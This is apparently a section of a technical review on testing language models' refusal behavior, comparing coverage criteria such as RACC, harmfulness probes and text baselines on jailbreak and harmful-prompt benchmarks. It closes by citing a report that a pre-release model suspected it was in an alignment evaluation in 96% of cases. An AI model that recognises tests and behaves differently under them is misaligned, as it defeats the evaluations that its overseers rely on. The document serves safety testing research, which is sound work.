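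Researchers have since applied neuron coverage to language models. In *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026), inputs designed to cause errors raised coverage significantly more than ordinary ones. But ordinary inputs can also raise coverage if they differ enough from the rest of the test suite, so an increase in coverage may not reliably identify inputs that cause errors.

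Wei, Zhang and colleagues showed this in *RACC* (2026) with suites of harmful requests for testing refusal. Harmless instructions contribute nothing to such a test, yet adding them to a suite raised the average of five neuron-based criteria by 22% on one benchmark and 43% on another. Adding harmful requests that the model had answered raised the average by only 10% and 13%. The simplest criterion, the share of neurons activated, was already about 99% or higher before any additions.

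### Counting clusters with RACC

As an alternative, Wei and colleagues proposed RACC, a set of six criteria that measure coverage only along directions related to safety. To find those directions, they recorded the model's hidden states in layers 15 to 18 of 32 for 100 harmful prompts, balanced across categories of harm. They used PCA to reduce each hidden state to 64 numbers, then K-means to divide the prompts into 32 clusters, averaging about three prompts each.

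Two of the criteria count clusters. Let T be the test suite, v_x the reduced hidden state of prompt x, μ_m the center of cluster m, c(x) the cluster whose center is nearest to v_x, and M the number of clusters. Cluster coverage is the share of clusters that the suite reaches:

SCC = |{m : c(x) = m for some x in T}| / M.

Boundary coverage counts only the clusters that contain a test far from the center:

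CBC = |{m : c(x) = m and ‖v_x − μ_m‖ > δ for some x in T}| / M.

The main experiments used a distance δ of 8. Boundary coverage is based on the idea that successful attacks often lie in the sparse regions between clusters, where the model's safety training may be less reliable.

In a smaller example, four cluster centers lie on a line at 0, 10, 20 and 30, and δ = 3. Tests at 1, 9, 14 and 21 reach the first three clusters, so cluster coverage is 3/4. Only the test at 14 is more than 3 from its nearest center, so boundary coverage is 1/4. Adding a paraphrase at 9.5 changes neither score. Adding a paraphrase of the prompt at 14 that lands at 16 raises boundary coverage to 2/4, because 16 is in the third cluster and more than 3 from its center.

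Wei and colleagues want a criterion that rewards new harmful prompts, especially jailbreaks, which succeed in getting a harmful answer. Synonymous prompts and harmless ones should add almost nothing. They tested this with Vicuna 7B, Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B on two collections of harmful prompts, SorryBench and the toxic part of ORBench. They used Vicuna to write the synonymous versions. The table gives the average relative increase over the original suite.

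| Prompts added | Cluster coverage, SorryBench | Cluster coverage, ORBench | Boundary coverage, SorryBench | Boundary coverage, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| new harmful prompts | 5.97% | 13.22% | 5.95% | 16.13% |
| synonymous prompts | 0.35% | 4.93% | 3.02% | 7.45% |
| harmless prompts | 0.00% | 1.17% | 1.56% | 3.75% |
| successful jailbreaks | 7.26% | 26.78% | 10.13% | 21.26% |

Both criteria rank the four kinds of prompts as intended and clearly improve on neuron coverage. The result for harmless prompts is reassuring because every prompt has a nearest center, so the formula doesn't exclude them. Harmless prompts presumably fall mostly in clusters that the suite has already reached.

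On SorryBench, however, the differences are very few clusters. The original suites reached about 27 of the 32 clusters on average. New prompts added about 1.6 clusters, jailbreaks 1.9, and synonyms 0.1. With so few clusters left to reach, chance has a large effect. In the main experiment with Vicuna, new prompts raised cluster coverage by 3.57%, which is a single cluster. In a later experiment on the same model and benchmark, also with 32 clusters, new prompts raised it by 12.22%.

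That later experiment also varied the number of clusters. With 32 clusters, new prompts raised coverage by 12.22% and synonyms by 2.04%. With 64, the increases were 2.46% and 1.99%, so the criterion barely distinguished between the two kinds of prompt. Wei and colleagues describe their criteria as robust to such settings, but this comparison suggests that cluster coverage is less robust.

### When synonyms raise coverage

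For Vicuna on ORBench, synonyms raised two of the other criteria more than new prompts did. The share of the 64 directions that at least one prompt activates strongly rose by 7.07% with synonyms and 2.25% with new prompts. The share of pairs of directions that a single prompt activates together rose by 9.37% with synonyms and 5.51% with new prompts. Cluster coverage still rose more with new prompts, by 12.31% compared with 5.64% for synonyms.

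A test of individual layers with Vicuna on SorryBench gave a similar result. At layer 17, synonyms raised the average of cluster coverage, boundary coverage and the pair criterion by 13.24%, more than new prompts did at any of the four layers.

These results are failures by the researchers' standard, but a tester might see them differently, because rewording a request can change whether a model refuses it. Extra wordings can therefore be useful tests, yet adding them would not raise a suite's score under a criterion that ignored synonyms entirely. The tester would have to check whether the synonyms that raise coverage are also the ones that change the model's response. Wei and colleagues report how much synonyms raise coverage, but not whether the model responded to them differently than to the originals.

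### Coverage depends on the calibration prompts

The 32 clusters come from 100 harmful prompts, so a suite that reaches all of them has covered only the kinds of harm in those prompts. The clusters seem to reflect kinds of harm. Among the directions that Wei and colleagues examined, one was strongest for prompts about deception, another for weapons and a third for self-harm. In suites of 100 prompts, cluster coverage was 34% higher with five categories of harm than with two, and 72% higher with ten. Coverage on most of the neuron-based criteria changed little or fell.

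In another experiment, the researchers built the clusters from only two categories. Cluster coverage was 17% lower for a test suite that shared one of those categories than for a suite that shared both, and 42% lower for a suite that shared neither. This supports their claim that RACC measures the intended concepts. But prompts about a kind of harm missing from the calibration set will also score poorly, even if they are what the test suite lacks. A tester who uses cluster coverage to decide when to stop therefore has to choose the calibration prompts as carefully as they would write a specification.

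RACC may be more useful for deciding which prompts to test first. Wei and colleagues built pools in which half of the prompts were synonymous or harmless, and ranked small batches by how much each would raise coverage. On SorryBench, selecting half of the batches with the three criteria that include the two cluster measures found an average of 66% of the useful prompts, compared with 25% for the neuron-based criteria and about 50% expected from random selection. In a second task, 70% of the prompts were failed attacks. Halfway through, the same three criteria had selected an average of 115 successful attacks, compared with 89 for the neuron-based criteria. The three criteria that don't use clusters averaged 75% in the first task and 114 successful attacks in the second. Most of the benefit in these tasks therefore seems to come from the safety-related directions, whether or not the tester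 divides them into clusters.

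## Whether internal classes predict behavior better than text features

Sorting prompts by their text takes very little computation and works for any model, including those whose hidden states a tester can't access. Internal classes are therefore worth using only if they predict behavior better than text features do. The AcTracer and RACC results don't show whether they do, because little of those methods' advantage seems to come from the clusters themselves. The most direct evidence comes from probes, which several researchers have compared with classifiers that use only the text.

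### Probes against word counts

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to distinguish malicious prompts from harmless ones in seven Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were more than 98% accurate on test prompts from the same collections as the training prompts. But a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts how often words and short word sequences (n-grams) occur in each kind of prompt, usually scored above 95%. Collections of malicious prompts differ so much in vocabulary from ordinary instructions that this test can hardly show whether a probe detects harmfulness or just particular words.

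To separate the two, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt while keeping its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that detects harm should classify the new version as harmless. GPT-4o then reworded the harmless versions so that they no longer followed the pattern of the malicious prompts. The table gives the probes' accuracy on AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions.

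| Model | Original prompts | Harmful content replaced | Replaced and reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The probes classified about three quarters of the harmless versions as malicious, but mostly stopped doing so once the phrasing changed. They also flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts, which contain alarming words. These three models could tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, answering correctly at least 96% of the time when asked directly, but the probes had learned an easier distinction.

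This is a problem for clustering too. In a plot of the hidden states, harmful prompts clustered with their harmless versions, while prompts from new collections formed separate clusters. K-means could easily group such prompts by phrasing and origin, and it uses no labels that could correct the grouping.

The probes did even worse on harmful prompts from collections they hadn't trained on. In Llama 3.1 8B, one probe flagged 42% of AdvBench's prompts as harmful, and another, trained on a different collection, flagged only 15%. But these figures depend on the cutoff score for calling a prompt harmful. If everything in a new collection scores a little lower than the training prompts did, a probe can miss most of the harmful prompts while still ranking them above the harmless ones.

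AUC avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a cutoff. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) used it on 13 collections of attacks, harmful requests and ordinary chat, always testing on a collection left out of the training. An ordinary probe on Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.98 on AdvBench and 0.81 on HarmBench, far from the collapse that Wang and colleagues reported. But the probes also had more varied training data, so the change of measure may explain only part of the difference.

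David and Fomin then improved the probes by adding an instruction after the user's message to classify it as malicious or benign, and applying the probe to the hidden state at the end of the instruction. This raised the average AUC by about 0.04 in Llama, 0.03 in Gemma 4 12B and 0.01 in Qwen3.5 9B. Asking the model to choose between the meaningless labels A and B improved average AUC about as much, so the act of classifying seems to matter more than the classes. But at a false alarm rate of 1%, the meaningful labels raised the share of malicious prompts caught in Llama by about 20 percentage points, while A and B lowered it by 8.

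These gains are real, but David and Fomin compared instructions with one another, not hidden states with text, and they don't claim that their probes measure true harmfulness. The hidden state a tester would use also follows an instruction that no user wrote, so it may separate requests well by what they ask for without reflecting the state from which the model would answer them.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, included a text classifier and used prompts chosen to make it fail. XSTest pairs its safe prompts with unsafe ones that contain the same alarming words. The probes were trained on four base models, which had no chat training, and each test used a type of prompt missing from the training set. The best text classifier, which counted sequences of three to five characters, had an AUC of 0.73 on XSTest. When it was trained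 on all of XSTest and tested on OR-Bench, its AUC was 0.64. The probes also did worse on OR-Bench.

| Base model | Probe, XSTest | Probe, OR-Bench | Harmless but alarming OR-Bench prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.88 | 0.75 | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.91 | 0.67 | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.90 | 0.70 | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.93 | 0.84 | 29% |

On XSTest, the probes clearly picked up information that character counts miss. On OR-Bench, their advantage shrank to 0.03 for Llama, which may be chance, and stayed large only for the biggest model. The probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions, so their false alarms came from prompts that merely sound harmful. The text classifier was also a weak baseline. It was trained on 450 prompts with no pretraining, whereas a modern sentence embedding would already represent "kill" and "murder" as related.

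### From labels to behavior

Harmfulness is a label that people give to prompts. A tester's classes have to predict what the model does with them.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) reports predictions of how three small models actually responded to factual questions that they got wrong or refused to answer. The text baselines used the question's words, length and topic, any year it mentioned, and a difficulty category assigned in advance. A probe on the hidden state just before the answer was more accurate than the best of these baselines by 7.4 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 points for Gemma 2 2B. For Llama 3.2 3B, the gain was only 2.2 points, which is within the noise.

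Predicting whether an answer would be correct was harder. For Qwen, the hidden state improved on the text baselines by only 2.4 points, again within the noise. On PopQA, a different set of factual questions, the gain was 4.4 points for Qwen and 24.9 for Llama. How much hidden states help therefore depends on both the model and the property being predicted, so classes that predict refusal well may not predict accuracy.

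The probe's advantage in predicting refusal came from detecting the first word of the reply, which can also be predicted from the next-token probabilities. Nearly all of Qwen's refusals began with "As of my knowledge cutoff", and when Kazei translated the probe's direction into tokens, the top ten were all versions of the word "as".

When a model reasons before answering, its first hidden states contain less information about the outcome. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) predicted success on math problems before the model had written anything. For GPT-OSS-20B with little reasoning, the probe's AUC was 0.78, compared with 0.68 for a word-count classifier. With extensive reasoning, the model solved more problems, but the probe's AUC fell to 0.64, compared with 0.58 for word counts. In one test of Qwen2.5-1.5B, question length alone predicted success better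 than the linear probe did (0.73 against 0.68). *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that decide whether to act or abstain, similarly reports that probes beat word counts only modestly before the reasoning but substantially after it. A tester could wait for the reasoning before recording the hidden states, but would then save much less computation.

Unlike probes, which learn from labeled outcomes, clusters depend on which prompts are close together. Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026) tested that closeness directly in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*. They studied routers, which select which of several models answers a prompt. One simple router finds the 100 training prompts most similar to the new one and picks the model that did best on them. They ran it once with an external text embedding and once with hidden states from layer 21 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

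The hard test left a whole source of prompts, such as all the grade-school math problems, out of training. The scores below combine the quality and cost of the answers on two collections of prompts.

| How the router chooses | RouterBench | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|
| same model for every prompt | 0.662 | 0.758 |
| neighbors in the text embedding | 0.662 | 0.753 |
| neighbors in the hidden states | 0.701 | 0.773 |

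For unfamiliar kinds of prompts, using neighbors from the text embedding worked no better than ignoring the prompt. Neighbors from the hidden states were more informative, partly because they more often called for the same answer format as the prompt. Most other routing methods also improved with hidden states. Avengers-Pro, which sorts prompts into clusters, improved on SPROUT, but its RouterBench score fell slightly, from 0.666 to 0.658.

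This is good evidence for hidden states as a measure of similarity, but it weakens the case for using the tested model's own hidden states. The router had to predict the results of 11 or 13 candidate models using hidden states from one small open-weight model, Qwen. For those candidates, Qwen's hidden states were an external embedding. A tester might get much of the benefit by replacing an ordinary sentence embedding with hidden states from an open-weight model.

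### Similar words and similar choices

*From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) compares hidden states with both behavior and text-based measures, but it uses behavior to predict hidden states, not the reverse. The study tested eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 5,000 English nouns. In each forced-choice trial, the model was given one noun and picked the two most closely related words from a list of 16. Two nouns counted as behaviorally similar if they led to similar picks. In a separate task, the model produced five associations of its own.

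The researchers then correlated several measures of similarity with the similarity of the nouns' hidden states. One measure used FastText, which gives each word a fixed vector learned from the text around it.

| Measure of similarity between nouns | Correlation with hidden-state similarity |
|---|---|
| hidden states of the other seven models | 0.74 |
| the model's forced choices | 0.43 |
| FastText | 0.20 |
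| the model's free associations | 0.18 |
| BERT | 0.11 |

Hidden states correlate more strongly with the model's choices (0.43) than with FastText (0.20), but this doesn't show that they predict the choices better than FastText does. Testing that would require correlating FastText with the choices and checking whether the result is below 0.43. The study's regression doesn't test it either, because it predicts the hidden-state similarity of new nouns. In that regression, adding the model's behavior to FastText, BERT and the other models raised the explained share of the variance only from about 0.57 to 0.59.

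On average, only one of the five nouns closest to a given noun in the hidden states was also among the five closest by forced choice. Choosing related nouns is a task about meaning, where hidden states should do well, and the results are little evidence of how well they predict refusal.

### A comparison that would answer the question

None of these studies divides the same prompts by keywords, by an external embedding and by hidden states, and then checks which division best predicts the model's behavior. A tester could do this with a few hundred requests, including many that the model sometimes refuses. Each request would need several paraphrases and translations, some for building the classes and the rest for scoring them. Keeping some requests entirely out of the building step would also help, because a class that works for new wordings of a familiar request may still fail on a new request.

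The three partitions need the same number of classes. The tester can get any number of keyword classes by running k-means on word counts. A 32-layer model offers 32 possible hidden-state partitions, which gives the hidden states extra opportunities to do well by chance, so the tester has to choose the layer using only the prompts that build the classes. Kazei points out that picking the best of 29 layers and the best of four text baselines favors the hidden states slightly even when they contain no signal. If one partition uses observed refusals to place its boundaries, as a probe does, the others should have them too.

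The score is within-class disagreement, D, on the held-out prompts. A single class count could favor one method by luck, so the tester should try several. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy (2025) did something similar with older models such as BERT and GPT-2 in *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?*, averaging how well clusters matched task labels over every level of clustering. The tester also needs more than one answer to each prompt. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) considers using text features, embeddings and neighboring prompts to decide which apparently successful prompts to run again.

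This example uses invented numbers. The held-out set has 400 prompts, half English paraphrases and half German translations, and the model refuses 120 of them. With all the prompts in one class, D is 0.42. Each partition divides the prompts into three classes.

| Partition | Refusals in each class | D |
|---|---|---|
| keywords | 60 of 100, 10 of 100, 50 of 200 | 0.35 |
| external embedding | 84 of 120, 24 of 160, 12 of 120 | 0.28 |
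| hidden states | 80 of 100, 30 of 200, 10 of 100 | 0.25 |

For the keywords, the three classes contribute 0.25 × 0.48, 0.25 × 0.18 and 0.5 × 0.375, which add up to about 0.35. The keywords reduce disagreement among the English prompts from 0.455 to 0.33. The keyword list is in English, so all 200 German translations fall into one class and their disagreement stays at 0.375.

If two answers to the same prompt disagree 20% of the time, D cannot fall below 0.20, so classes could reduce it by at most 0.22. The keywords achieve 31% of that reduction, the embedding 63% and the hidden states 76%.

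The hidden states predict behavior better than the embedding, but only by 0.03. If the 400 prompts are ten wordings each of 40 requests, they are much less informative than 400 unrelated prompts. The tester can estimate how much of the gap could be due to chance by drawing 40 requests at random with replacement, keeping all ten wordings of each, recomputing the difference, and repeating this a thousand times. If most of the results lie between −0.02 and 0.08, the experiment hasn't shown that hidden states are better than the embedding, which is easier to use.

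For tests of refusal, the tester should also partition the prompts a fourth way, by the probability that the reply opens with a refusal, to see whether clustering adds any predictive power beyond that probability.

### Whether classes survive a new model

A team that wants to reuse its classes for regression testing on a new model can either keep the list of prompts in each class, or keep the cluster centers and cutoffs and sort the prompts again using the new model's hidden states. The lists stay fixed, but the new model may no longer treat the prompts in a class alike. The centers work only if the new model's hidden states lie roughly where the old model's did.

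The old centers are useless for a model that another company trained from scratch, because the individual numbers in a hidden state have no fixed meaning. But texts that are neighbors in one model may also be neighbors in another. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared 24 open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on 2,048 texts from the web. Layers at corresponding depths of different models tended to give a text similar neighbors, while distant layers of the same model did not. In one example, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of a text's ten nearest neighbors, while layers 10 and 30 of the Llama model shared none.

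A tester who moves to a new model therefore has to find the matching layer first. Neighborhoods that models share aren't necessarily useful. Many of the neighbors in that example had little in common except that they ended by inviting readers to follow someone on Twitter. In the study of nouns, one model's nearest neighbors overlapped by only about half with those from the other seven models combined. As with Wu and Khosla's sentences, broad classes should carry over better than narrow ones.

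Reusing a probe is more promising after an update, because an update usually starts from an existing model. Tsatsos applied each base model's probe, unchanged, to two successors, a chat model and a model trained on reasoning written by the stronger DeepSeek-R1. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. If nothing else had changed, the probe would keep a fraction of the separation between safe and unsafe prompts equal to the cosine of the angle, or 87% for 30 degrees. In the reasoning models it kept 88% to 98%, more than the cosines of their angles. The probe's AUC on XSTest changed by no more than 0.03 in any successor.

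The cutoffs held up less well. At the same cutoff, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless but alarming OR-Bench prompts in the base models and 38% to 68% in the reasoning models. So if a tester's classes are bands along a direction, an update may keep the prompts in the same order but move many of them into a different band. The tester would then have to reset the cutoffs using newly graded answers.

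Olmo 3 7B has published checkpoints from its whole training run, which show in more detail when directions change. Its harmfulness directions fall into three groups, from the earlier part of pretraining, late pretraining and chat training. The largest single shift comes at the start of chat training, when the model first learns from example answers, and the directions change little after that. The relations between kinds of harm settle much earlier. For most of training, for example, the direction for violence stays close to the general harmfulness direction, while the direction for privacy violations stays further away.

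If other models behave similarly, classes should hold up better after another round of chat training than after a change of base model. But this evidence comes from one model at one layer, and a large shift doesn't always matter, since Tsatsos's probes kept working when the base model became a chat model. To check whether the classes still hold, the tester has to grade some new answers from each class and see whether its members still get the same outcome. Checking only that an old direction still separates standard harmful prompts from ordinary instructions isn't enough, because directions in Olmo did that well even before training began, when the hidden states could reflect little more than the words.

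### Access to hidden states

Two sets of agreements in late 2026 gave some outside evaluators more access to commercial models. In October, Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had employee-like access. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports, and its other evaluators get less access. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within an agreed scope. Either arrangement might or might not include recording hidden states, so an evaluator who wants to build internal classes should settle this in advance.

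Other testers can use an open-weight model's hidden states instead, much as Torti and colleagues did. In principle, they could also infer a closed model's similarities from its choices, but Schiekiera and colleagues needed about 1.6 million forced-choice trials per model for 5,000 nouns, and a full set of prompts would be much harder to cover.

A model that recognizes a test may also represent a request differently than it would in ordinary use. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.
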